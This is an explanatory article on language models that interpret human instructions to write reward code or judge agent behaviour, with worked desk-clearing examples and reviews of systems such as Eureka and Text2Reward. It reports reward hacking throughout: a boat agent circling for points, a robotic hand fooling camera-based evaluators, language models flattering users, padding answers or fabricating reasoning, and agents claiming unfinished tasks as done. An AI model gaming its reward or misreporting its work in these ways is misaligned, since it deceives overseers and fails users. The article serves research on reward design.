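# Language models as interpreters of human intent for specifying agent rewards

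## What it means to specify a reward, and where the language model comes in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total of these numbers. An agent can control a robot arm, play a video game, or be a language model in training, in which case its actions are the words it outputs.

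Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal version. In state s the agent picks action a with probability π(a | s), where π is the policy. The reward function R turns each step into a number r, and training looks for the π with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nothing else enters the objective. If people wanted something that R leaves out, training has no way of putting it back.

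So somebody has to turn what people want into R. Researchers increasingly use a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, for part of this work. A person describes what they want in ordinary words, and the model helps turn that description into a reward. How well this works depends a great deal on how the method handles what the person left unsaid.

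Leaving things unsaid is dangerous even when the reward looks sensible. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game awards no points directly for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and trained the agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored, on average, 20 percent higher than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

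This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. The score was a reasonable choice. Human players who want to win the race collect points along the way, so for them a high score and winning probably go together well enough. But once a search for points alone had explored the whole map, a high score no longer meant winning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had collected around 60 such cases, point out in *Specification gaming* that a poor learning algorithm may miss the loophole and end up close to the intended behaviour, while a very good one finds it, so better training calls for better rewards. The problem persists in larger systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers padded answers, flattery of the user and fabricated reasoning in language models, along with further cases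 in image generators and agents.

### One instruction, two readings

Suppose a person tells a household robot, "Clear the desk before my guests arrive." The desk has a mug, a cable and some loose papers on it.

If the papers are rubbish, such as old printouts and envelopes, clearing the desk could mean throwing them out. But if they matter and the person ran out of time halfway through sorting them, it could mean putting them somewhere safe, in order, where their owner can find them. Each is a *reading* of the instruction, an interpretation precise enough to determine a reward function. The *intent* is what the person actually wants, including what they want done with the papers, which they never mentioned.

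An engineer in a hurry might skip the question and reward the robot if the desktop is empty when the doorbell rings. The robot would then earn the full reward whether it cleared everything into the bin or the drawer. Training would favour whichever took less effort, probably the bin.

To state the problem properly, let u be the instruction, c the context (the room, the state of the papers, what this person has asked for before) and t the unknown intent. Bayes' rule gives

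P(t | u, c) ∝ P(u | t, c) × P(t | c)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side must be computed for every candidate intent and the results rescaled to sum to one. P(t | c) is how plausible an intent is before the person speaks, and P(u | t, c) is how likely a person with that intent would be to choose these words. Their rescaled product is the posterior, the probability of each intent given what the person said and the context.

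Someone whose papers are rubbish might well say "clear the desk", but so might someone whose papers matter, since it would not occur to most people that a helper might throw them away. The two likelihoods are close, so the words are weak evidence of what the person wants. The answer has to come from the context, such as whether the top sheet is a tax form or whether the wastebasket already holds a pile of similar sheets.

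In other cases a listener can learn a lot from the choice of words. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to a flight-booking assistant, with t replaced by the person's preferences over airline, price and so on. A customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. The customer could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, which is evidence that the airline mattered more than the price. An assistant that looked only at the chosen flight would miss this and might conclude that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights. It is still unclear whether the customer generally likes cheap flights. The assistant keeps that uncertainty by using its posterior as the prior for the next booking, where another sentence from the customer can reduce it.

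### Keeping the distribution, or keeping the winner

Once a system has a posterior, it can keep all of it or only the most probable reading. A toy experiment in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) is small enough to work through the difference by hand. It has three blocks, one red and plain, one blue and plain, and one blue and striped. A goal is a pair of blocks to be placed side by side, and an instruction may mention only one feature of each block. If the teacher says, "Put the blue block next to the red one," the instruction could refer to either blue block.

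Their simplest learner initially treats all three goals as equally likely, and treats every valid instruction for a given goal as equally likely. The words don't fit the third goal, blue beside blue. There are 7 valid ways to ask for red beside plain blue and 8 ways to ask for red beside striped blue, so the likelihoods are 1/7 and 1/8. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 8/15 (about 53%) for the plain block and 7/15 (about 47%) for the striped one.

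A learner that keeps only the most probable goal picks the plain block every time it is given that sentence. A teacher who means the striped block therefore always gets the wrong result, and the learner's output doesn't show that the choice was nearly even. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also mention drawing a goal at random from the posterior, which spreads the errors so that they don't all fall on teachers who mean the striped block. With these numbers, though, a random draw is right about 50% of the time, slightly less often than always picking the plain block.

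That last point is the best argument for keeping only the most probable reading. If every mistake is equally bad and the system has no chance to ask, that reading is the best single guess, and keeping the others doesn't help. In the desk example, however, throwing away a paper that mattered is worse than filing one that didn't, and the robot could ask. A system can take account of either fact only if it still has the probability of the second reading when it acts.

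One weakness of the formula is that it only ranks the readings somebody has listed. For example, the person might want the papers moved to the dining table because the guests are coming to go through them together. If that reading isn't on the list, its probability is zero whatever the context. A *usable distribution* over readings therefore has to include the readings people mean, weight them about right, and affect the reward or the action. A system that writes out a list of possibilities and then ignores it would fail the last requirement.

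### Where the interpreter comes from

Before large language models, systems had to learn the mapping from words to reward from labelled data. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) worked in a small grid world of coloured blocks. They trained a reward model on pairs of an instruction and a finished state that satisfied it, using the agent's own attempts as counterexamples. The agent succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000 pairs and needed more than 100,000 to reach its best performance, although the instructions came from a formal language with only 990 of them. The researchers also had to decide whether a block in the top right corner counts as "above" one in the bottom left, and they ruled, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that every spatial relation meant immediate adjacency. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and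 colleagues (2019) collected ten demonstrations per task in simulated houses and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain them. In houses absent from the training data, the learned reward led to success on 36.4% of tasks when used by a planner with complete knowledge of the house, but only 8% with ordinary trial-and-error learning. A network that copied the demonstrators' actions succeeded on 8.5%. The rationale for learning a reward is that "go to the fruit bowl" names the same goal in every house even though the route differs. Their commands all followed the patterns "go to X" and "move X to Y", and where a house had two beds, the agent could not ask which one was meant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) still listed generalisation to new goals and environments as the difficulty with existing work, and proposed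 generating extra goals during training to ease it.

These systems learned what words meant only from the examples they were given, and no grid world contains the fact that people keep tax forms. A pretrained language model has at least been exposed to that kind of fact in letters, manuals and stories, which is the main reason to consider it as an interpreter. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Design with Language Models* that the scale of the training text lets such models capture "commonsense priors about human behavior". Their example is a person who wants a "versatile" negotiating agent. Versatility seems hard to write as a formula, and collecting enough labelled negotiations for each new user would be expensive, but giving a description or a few examples in plain language takes almost no effort.

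The hope is that the language model can supply both factors in Bayes' rule. Text records what people tend to want in a given situation, which bears on P(t | c), and how they put their wishes into words, which bears on P(u | t, c). The model can supply the second factor directly. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) prompts a language model to role-play a person who wants cocoa, then one who wants noodles, and compares the probability the model assigns to the user's actual sentence in each role. "I want a cake" should be more probable in the cocoa role.

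There are reasons to doubt that a language model can reliably infer what a user wants. Text describes people in general, while the desk belongs to one person with particular papers. People are also least likely to write down their most obvious assumptions. Kwon and colleagues themselves said it was unclear how much the prompt would need to be reworded before a model reliably inferred a user's intent. A model may also contain plenty of relevant knowledge and still output a single confident interpretation without mentioning the alternatives.

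### Misreading and misjudging

An interpreter can get the reward wrong in two ways. In a *misreading*, the reward expresses something other than what the person meant, as when a robot is rewarded for putting papers in the bin that the person wanted to keep. In a *misjudging*, the criterion is right, but the model wrongly judges whether it was met. For example, the robot should be rewarded for storing the papers safely in the drawer, but the model checks a photograph of the room and gives full marks even though the papers have slipped behind the desk.

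Krakovna and colleagues give an example of each. In one task, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. The height measurement was accurate, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the evaluators, who knew what a grasp was, mistakenly thought they had seen one.

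The same split appears in recent work on language models as judges, whose verdicts on behaviour serve as the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, note that errors in such judging include "misspecified criteria as well as wrong verdicts". A wrong verdict can be a false positive, which accepts a bad output, or a false negative, which rejects a good one. *OSReward* (2026), which examines judges of agents that operate computers, finds both kinds. Some judges pass an unfinished task, typically because the agent claimed to have completed it, and some fail a finished one because the agent took an unexpected route.

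Error rates of this kind cannot show whether a judge has misread what someone wanted. To count false positives, somebody must first decide what a correct output is. Gupta and Joshi observe that this is already a choice, because a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a success under one criterion and a false positive under another. A judge could apply the criterion "desk empty, papers in the bin" without either kind of error and still reward an agent for throwing away papers the person wanted to keep.

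Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge scoring each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one greatly reduced the credit given for criteria that the answers didn't meet, but it didn't make up for what the rubric had left out. Even with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. Factual correctness and conciseness had also declined. The evaluators were language models too, so their preferences aren't conclusive evidence of quality.

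Sometimes the two failures are hard to tell apart. The reward that Fu and colleagues learned from demonstrations often rewarded the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. The network may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have learned the right goal but failed to detect that the agent was still holding the object. It is hard to tell which, because the network only outputs a number and there is no written criterion to check. If a language model writes out its interpretation of the goal in words or code, a person can at least object to it before training begins.

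### From instruction to behaviour

The path from the person's words to the robot's conduct has three steps:

instruction → reading → reward → trained behaviour

In the first step, the interpreter decides what "clear the desk" means, or assigns probabilities to several meanings. In the second, the reading becomes a reward, either as code that a language model writes or as a question that a judge answers about each attempt. In the third, the agent practises until its policy earns as much of that reward as it can find. A misreading can enter at the first step, or at the second if the code fails to express the reading. Misjudging enters when the judge scores the attempts. In the third step, the agent searches for whatever behaviour either error rewards, as happened in the lagoon.

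Doubt about the papers can be lost early on this path. The training objective takes a single number at each step, so a system with two readings of the instruction must either combine them into that number or have a rule for stopping to ask. If it does neither, the robot trains on one reading exactly as it would if the person had spelled it out.

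## Language models that write the reward as code

A language model can turn a description in words into a numerical reward by writing the reward function as a short program. Language models have seen a great deal of code in training, and the program can score every step of the agent's practice without calling the model again.

### From instruction to program and back

The model starts with the instruction and a description of the environment, which covers the quantities the simulator tracks, such as object positions and the robot's joint angles. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an expert wrote this description as a set of Python classes. The prompt also included descriptions of useful functions and, in some runs, one similar instruction with its verified reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the simulator's own source code instead of an expert's description.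 A script extracted the part that computes what the agent observes and left out any existing reward.

The model then writes a function that takes these quantities and returns a number. A reward given only for success is *sparse*, and an agent that starts by moving at random may never receive it. So the model usually writes a *dense* reward, which also credits steps along the way, such as bringing the hand closer to the object. Choosing these extra rewards is called reward shaping, and human engineers mostly do it by trial and error.

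The next step is to check that the program runs. If it crashes, Xie and colleagues return the error message to the model for repair, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. Ma and colleagues instead sample 16 programs at once, and in every environment at least one program in the first batch ran. Both checks catch bugs, but neither can detect that the model misread the user's intent, because a program that rewards putting a tax form in the bin still runs without error.

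A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent on the reward in simulation, and the language model receives feedback on the results. In *Text2Reward*, a person watches videos of the trained agent and comments in plain words. *Eureka* automatically generates text listing how each component of the reward and an overall task score changed during training. The language model then revises the reward function, and the process repeats.

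### A reward function for the desk

For "Clear the desk before my guests arrive", a model might write something like this (an invented example):

```python
def compute_reward(state):
    items = [state.mug, state.cable] + state.papers
    cleared = mean(not x.on_desk for x in items)
    papers_away = mean(p.in_bin or p.in_drawer for p in state.papers)
    mug_hit = state.mug.impact_force > 20.0
    total = cleared + 0.5 * papers_away - 2.0 * mug_hit
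    return total, {"cleared": cleared, "papers_away": papers_away,
                   "mug_hit": mug_hit}
```

Here `mean` gives the fraction of items for which the condition holds. The line for `papers_away` uses `or`, so putting the papers in the bin earns the same as putting them in the drawer, just as it did under the hurried engineer's reward. No line checks the order of the papers, so a shuffled heap in the drawer scores as well as a neat stack. The first line treats the cable as clutter, though it might be the charger a guest will ask for.

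The line for `mug_hit` shows the method at its best, because the model added the unstated assumption that the person wanted the mug in one piece. But the model also had to choose the weight of 2.0. If there are five papers, the mug is one of seven items. If an impact also lasts one step, sweeping the mug onto the floor loses 2 points once, while having it off the desk earns 1/7 of a point per step. Ignoring the discount factor, sweeping therefore gives a higher total reward if it gets the mug off the desk more than 14 steps sooner. Nobody who asks for a clear desk has a figure like that in mind, and the model probably had no particular reason for it either.

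Some interpretations of an instruction can't be expressed in the reward code. Ma and colleagues restrict the code to variables that already exist in the environment: "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables." If the simulator doesn't record what is printed on each sheet, no reward function can treat a tax form differently from an old envelope, even if the model's interpretation distinguishes them.

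### Three systems from 2023

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model the least freedom. Engineers wrote a set of reward terms in advance, and the model only chose among them and set their numbers. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

where rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that difference into a penalty of zero or more, and wᵢ is its weight. For example, a term for body height h would use r = h − ψ, with ψ the desired height. One call to the language model expands the instruction into a description of the motion, following a template, and a second call turns the description into values for w and ψ. Without the first call the model tended to forget things. Asked to open a drawer, it often rewarded the drawer for being open but gave the hand no reason to approach the handle.

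Yu and colleagues used model predictive control, rather than reinforcement learning, to find the behaviour. A planner searches for a good short sequence of actions in the simulator, starts to carry it out and keeps replanning. This is fast enough for a person to watch the robot and correct it at once. Four instructions in a row got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

Some of their tasks did test interpretation. Given the instruction "It's late in the afternoon, make the robot head towards the sunset," the robot succeeded if it faced west. That takes knowledge of the world, but it leaves little room for disagreement about what the speaker wants. Where there is real doubt, a design that asks for numbers tends to hide it, because an uncertain value looks like any other. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt this system to compare it with their own, their prompt included the line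 "If you are not sure what value to use, just use your best judge."

Xie and colleagues let the model write the whole reward function, and they discuss ambiguity more directly than the other two teams. In one of their examples, a user asks a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge could do damage. They also compare "clean up the desk" with an instruction to pick up the items and put them in the drawer below, and write that "both descriptions specify the same intent". They consider the longer version useful because its intermediate goals make learning easier, but it also rules out putting the items in the bin, which "clean up the desk" allows.

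Their main demonstration of resolving ambiguity uses a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and the instruction "control the Ant to lie down". The first policy made the robot lie down the wrong way up. After seeing the video, the user said which way the torso should face, and the model wrote a new reward that produced the right pose. This correction came after a full training run, and it was possible only because the misreading was visible on video. If a robot filed papers in the wrong order, a video might not reveal the mistake. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, although they looked only at the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would.

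*Eureka* adds a search in which the model writes 16 reward functions per round, an agent trains on each, and the best one goes back to the model with its training statistics as the starting point for the next round. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times per environment, for a total of 400 programs per final reward. When the model received only the overall score rather than the full statistics, results on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average. With a curriculum that began with easier training, the method got a simulated hand to spin a pen, which Ma and colleagues present as a first.

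| System | What the model writes | What drives revision | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Weights and targets for ready-made reward terms | A user watching the robot live | Reliable on 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% for a baseline using ready-made skills |
| Xie and colleagues | A complete reward function | A user watching videos after training | Similar to or better than expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks |
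| Ma and colleagues | A complete reward function with separate components | A score supplied with the benchmark | Matched or beat expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 tasks |

All three used OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so their success rates are out of date. The rates are also hard to compare because the tasks differ, as do the people or programs that judge success.

### Who supplies the score

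In *Eureka*, the choice among candidate programs depends on a fitness function F, which gives a trained policy a score. Ma and colleagues define the problem as finding the reward function R that maximises

F(A_M(R))

where A_M(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces in environment M when trained on R. The instruction doesn't appear in this expression. It goes into the prompt and influences which programs the model proposes, but F alone decides which of them wins.

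People wrote F as part of the benchmark. For "To open the cabinet door", F is 1 if the cabinet's position variable exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For making a humanoid robot "run as fast as possible", F is the progress made since the previous step. For a task that asks two hands to "hold and swing the cup together", F requires the cup to be within 0.785 radians, or about 45 degrees, of a target orientation. The word "swing" doesn't imply that target. Before the language model saw each instruction, somebody had already defined its meaning precisely enough for a computer to check.

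The descriptions of three door tasks seem to have been reversed by accident. The text for DoorCloseInward, for example, asks for "a closed door to be opened", but F rewards a handle distance below 0.5, which presumably means that the door is shut. A reward function that followed the sentence would score lower than one that followed the task's name, so the search would keep the second. A high score on such a task therefore can't show that the model understood the sentence, since the search can correct a wrong interpretation as long as one of the candidates happens to fit F.

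*Eureka* mainly demonstrates skill at reward engineering. Given a formal test of success that is too sparse to learn from, the language model can write a dense reward that trains an agent to pass it, and this reward often works better than an expert's. Interpretation plays some part, because the model has to work out from the text and the code which variables matter. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are already good at that part. When their method started from human-written rewards, it improved even on poor ones, and they take this to mean that designers usually know which variables are relevant but are less good at building a reward from them.

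Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want, and they tested a variant without it. The model wrote one reward per round for the running humanoid, and a person's comments replaced the automatic statistics. Twenty people uninvolved in the research then compared videos of this robot with videos of the best robot from the original search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. Experts had written "run as fast as possible" both as a sentence and as a formula, and both left out something most viewers cared about.

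### Four hundred programs, one reading

A system that writes 400 programs might seem to be considering many interpretations. In principle a batch of samples could hold some information about them. If the model wrote ten reward functions for the desk, and six sent the papers to the drawer while four sent them to the bin, the split would be a rough sign that the instruction allows both. (Whether such splits match what people mean is a separate question, taken up in "Whether language models hold more than one reading of an instruction".)

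*Eureka* uses the batch differently. Suppose F checks only whether the desktop is empty when the doorbell rings. Each of the ten programs trains an agent, and the agents that use the bin finish in time more often because it is closer than the drawer. *Eureka* therefore selects a bin program. Only the latest winning reward and its training statistics stay in the model's context for the next round, so the context has no record that six of the ten programs rewarded using the drawer.

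The search also weights the readings wrongly. It favors those that an agent can learn quickly and that happen to score well on F, whereas Bayes' rule would raise the probability of those that fit the words and the context. How easily a robot can be trained to use the bin is not evidence of whether the papers matter.

The candidates differ mostly in how well the algorithm can learn from them, rather than in how they interpret the task. The revisions that Ma and colleagues illustrate change a constant, replace one mathematical form with another, or add a component such as a penalty for spinning too fast. They also advise the model to rescale a component that dominates the others, and to change or discard one whose value hardly moves during training. When F captures what people want, these revisions are sensible, and discarding the lower-scoring candidates loses nothing useful.

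### Work since 2025

Newer methods are still often compared with Eureka, and several keep its loop and change one part. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a few of these. CARD (2024) pairs a component that writes reward code with an evaluator that analyses the agent's attempts. ORSO (2024) divides a limited training budget among candidate rewards using metrics fixed in advance, and STRIDE (2025) adds a detailed description of the system to a search like Eureka's.

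Cardenoso and Caarls try to replace the human-written score. They argue that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is". Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a plain-language description of the robot and the task. A language model then proposes a measure of success and writes code to compute it and rank the candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt does this three times, and the three resulting analysers vote on the best reward function.

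Each analyser is in effect a separate interpretation of the task, so using several comes closer than anything in *Eureka* to keeping more than one interpretation. But the vote is meant to smooth out randomness in the model's answers, and it produces a single winner. If two analysers measured whether the desk was empty and the third measured whether the papers were safe, the third would be outvoted whenever it disagreed with the other two.

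Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole procedure ten times on each of five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. When they retrained agents with new random seeds, the average reward function did worse than the simulator's default on every task, with both LEARN-Opt and Eureka. The best of the ten often did well. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run forward, the default reward gave an average speed of 7.04, while LEARN-Opt's ten runs averaged 5.30 and its best run reached 8.07. However, Cardenoso and Caarls appear to have picked out that best run using metrics they wrote themselves. When they supplied those metrics during the search, the ten-run average rose to 7.01 and the standard deviation across runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The search can work without human-written metrics, but the outcome of any one run was then much less dependable.

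Every metric also depends on a human judgment, even one for whether a cabinet is open. Cardenoso and Caarls set the threshold at 0.35, whereas the original *Eureka* benchmark used 0.39, a trivial difference for a cabinet.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have the model write reward code by stages. GPT-4o splits a long task into subtasks such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object". It writes one function that works out the current subtask from the state of the environment and another, Φ, that measures overall progress. The reward at each step is

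γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + bonus if sₜ₊₁ meets the success condition

The first two terms reward progress and penalize losing ground. When they are summed over an episode of T steps with the usual discounting, the intermediate values cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The starting value Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, and the other term shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. In the long run, the agent therefore can't gain by going back and forth to collect rewards for progress, as the boat did with its targets. Zhang and colleagues use this established result to prove that the best policy under their reward is also the best policy under the success bonus alone. On two difficult tasks, including lifting a peg upright, they report nearly 100% success, while the earlier methods they tested stayed below 15%.

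This separates defining the goal from guiding training, which the other systems mix together. If the model writes a poor progress function, training may be slow or may stall, but the theorem guarantees that the optimal behaviour stays the same. The theorem doesn't correct a misreading of intent, because only the success condition expresses intent. If that condition is "desk empty", throwing everything in the bin satisfies it as well as putting everything in the drawer, however carefully the model describes the stages of tidying.

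### Uncertainty about code and uncertainty about intent

One recent method does put uncertainty in its title. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, has a language model write several versions of each component of a reward function and gives the component an uncertainty score,

U = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic)

S_text measures how similar the versions are as strings of characters. S_semantic compares them using CodeBERT, a network trained on code and natural language that represents each piece of code as a list of numbers. If U is high, the model writes more alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one. A second stage tunes the weights and thresholds by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. Although the method is called Bayesian, this stage does not estimate a posterior over what somebody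 meant.

Would U detect the doubt about the papers? Take two versions of one line from the desk program:

```python
papers_away = mean(p.in_bin for p in state.papers)
papers_away = mean(p.in_drawer for p in state.papers)
```

These two readings differ by one short word. Turning one line into the other takes six single-character edits, and the longer line has 53 characters. If S_text is one minus the edits divided by that length, a common way to compute it, the text similarity is about 0.89. Since U is one minus the larger of the two similarities, it can't exceed about 0.11, whatever similarity CodeBERT gives, and the component would count as settled.

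The measure can also err the other way. If one version rewards putting papers in the drawer by counting sheets and another does so by an exponential function of distance, the two may look quite different and get a high U, despite reflecting the same interpretation of what the person wants. And if every version contains `p.in_bin or p.in_drawer`, U is zero even though the instruction is still ambiguous.

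An unclear instruction probably does sometimes make the model write code that varies a lot, and a high U would then be a real warning. But Mo's system responds by choosing the most consistent version, whereas a system designed to capture intent would report the disagreement or ask the user. The method does seem to improve benchmark results. Mo reports a success rate of 65.6% on the two-handed manipulation tasks, against 55.3% for Eureka, and says that the uncertainty step cut training iterations by 20% on average. These are one author's results in a preprint, and they measure how efficiently the system finds a reward that scores highly on the benchmark's own metrics.

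### Reading the program before training

Code has the large advantage that a person can read it and test it without training anything, unlike a learned reward network or a judge whose standard is only implicit in its verdicts. For example, someone can test the desk program in seconds by describing two finished rooms by hand, one with the papers in the bin and one with them in the drawer, with everything else cleared away. The function returns 1.5 for both, which shows that the `or` lets throwing the papers away earn as much as putting them in the drawer.

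The repair is just as quick. Someone who wants the papers kept can delete `p.in_bin or`, and the same test then gives 1.0 for the bin and 1.5 for the drawer. Throwing everything away still earns two thirds of the full reward, so a careful reader would add a penalty for it.

The systems described here make little use of this. Their automatic checks test whether the program runs and returns output of the right type. Xie and colleagues kept the code from the people giving feedback so that users without programming experience could take part. This makes the method easier to use, but it also means that users can't catch a misreading until after training. A model could presumably write the two test rooms itself and ask the user in plain words which one they prefer, so the user would not need to program.

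Inspection has limits even for experts. A reader can see what a program rewards more easily than what it leaves out, so it is easy to overlook that the desk function has no line about the order of the papers. The effects of weights are also hard to foresee, as with the mug. Ma and colleagues found that their generated rewards mostly correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and less so on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the agents performed much better by the benchmark's score. An engineer reviewing such a function might reject a good reward because it looked wrong, or learn to approve strange ones because they usually work.

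Some goals can't be reduced to variables. Yu and colleagues give the example of "walk gracefully", which is hard to describe in words and even harder to write as a formula over joint angles. But a person can often recognise a graceful walk on sight, which is one reason to have a model judge the behaviour directly instead of writing reward code.

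## Language models that judge the agent's behaviour

A language model can judge whether a walk is graceful without a formula for gracefulness. It receives a record of what the agent did and a statement of what the person wanted, and it returns a verdict, which a few lines of code turn into a reward. The verdict may be a score for one attempt, a choice between two attempts, or a set of marks against a written rubric. These formats differ in the step at which they discard uncertainty about what the person meant.

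### Scoring one attempt

Kwon and colleagues used the simplest kind of score, yes or no. Each prompt to GPT-3 combined four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A short program searched the reply for "Yes" or "No" and gave the agent 1 or 0. If it found neither, it skipped the episode. The user stated the objective only once, before training began.

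The first test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing. The agent accepted or rejected offers on behalf of imaginary users with fixed rules, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the sum, or below 60%. The prompt contained either ten offers, each with the agent's response and a yes or no, or a single example with a short explanation, but never the rule itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network on the same examples without the explanations.

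With ten examples, the language model and the network did about equally well. With one example and an explanation, the language model stayed accurate, while the network got much worse. Removing the explanation cut the language model's accuracy by about 32% on average. This drop makes sense because an example in which the user turns down 20% of the money fits both the 30% rule and the 60% rule.

A second experiment used descriptions instead of examples. The prompt listed the four possible outcomes of a simple two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked which of them satisfied a named objective, such as the greatest total welfare. The model's answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt named no objective. Agents trained on these answers were right 88% of the time, compared with 54% when no objective was named. The agents could do better than the model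 because an agent needs only one acceptable outcome, while the model got no credit for an answer that included any wrong one.

The prompt also made the model define each idea before applying it, so it is possible to tell whether a wrong answer came from misunderstanding the idea or misapplying it. A yes or no answer alone would not distinguish the two. Under "Rawlsian fairness", the right outcome is the one that leaves the worse-off player as well off as possible. The model instead defined it in terms of the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward. Kwon and colleagues count this definition as partly correct, but it misunderstands the idea. The model defined the other three ideas correctly but still sometimes misapplied them, choosing the wrong outcomes.

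The third task was a longer negotiation, in which the agent, Alice, bargained in a style the user wanted with a partner over how to divide books, hats and balls. The prompt contained three example negotiations with explanations.

| Task | Judge's labels correct | Comparison labels correct | Agent trained on the judge | Agent trained on the comparison | Agent trained on the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
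| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The baseline is the small network in the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation task, and the prompt without an objective in the two-player games. In the negotiation task, the network needed hundreds more examples to match the language model. It did match the language model's labelling accuracy for the "versatile" style, but only because about 70% of the negotiations were not versatile and the network answered "no" 96% of the time. The agent trained on the network's labels learned much less, because a reward that is nearly always 0 gives an agent almost nothing to learn from.

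The researchers had defined "versatile" as never making the same proposal twice, but the word can be read in other ways. They therefore also ran a pilot study in which ten people chose a style, marked three negotiations as showing it or not, and explained why. On a 1-to-5 scale of fit with the style, the participants rated agents trained on their own examples 3.72 and agents trained on the same examples with the answers reversed 1.56. The examples clearly steered the judge, although an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline. The explanations seem to have shaped the judge's interpretation of a style more than the word for it did. In a separate test with the "stubborn" style, replacing the word with synonyms lowered labelling accuracy from 97% to 91%, while changing or removing the explanations lowered it to 79%.

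Kwon and colleagues list the yes-or-no reward as a limitation and suggest using the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this with a scale from 1 to 10. Their judge receives a text and a summary of it, and the system records the probability P(i) of each possible score i as the next word. The reward is the average

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

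rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Human raters preferred the summaries from a model trained this way to those from the starting model 74% of the time.

The ten probabilities could represent some doubt about intent, but the average removes it. Suppose the robot puts the papers in the bin, and the judge gives half its probability to 10, because the papers may be rubbish, and half to 1, because they may matter. The average is 5.5. If the robot instead leaves some of the clutter behind, and the judge splits its probability evenly between 5 and 6, the average is also 5.5. The agent receives the same reward for risking the loss of important papers as for a half-finished job.

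### Scoring what a camera sees

The judges so far needed somebody to write code that describes the agent's behaviour in words. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can work from the picture instead. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with captions. CLIP turns a sentence into a list of numbers, g, and an image into another list of the same length, v. During training, the lists for matching pairs move closer together. The reward for a moment in the simulation is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

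R = (g · v) / (|g| |v|)

which comes closer to 1 the better the picture fits the sentence.

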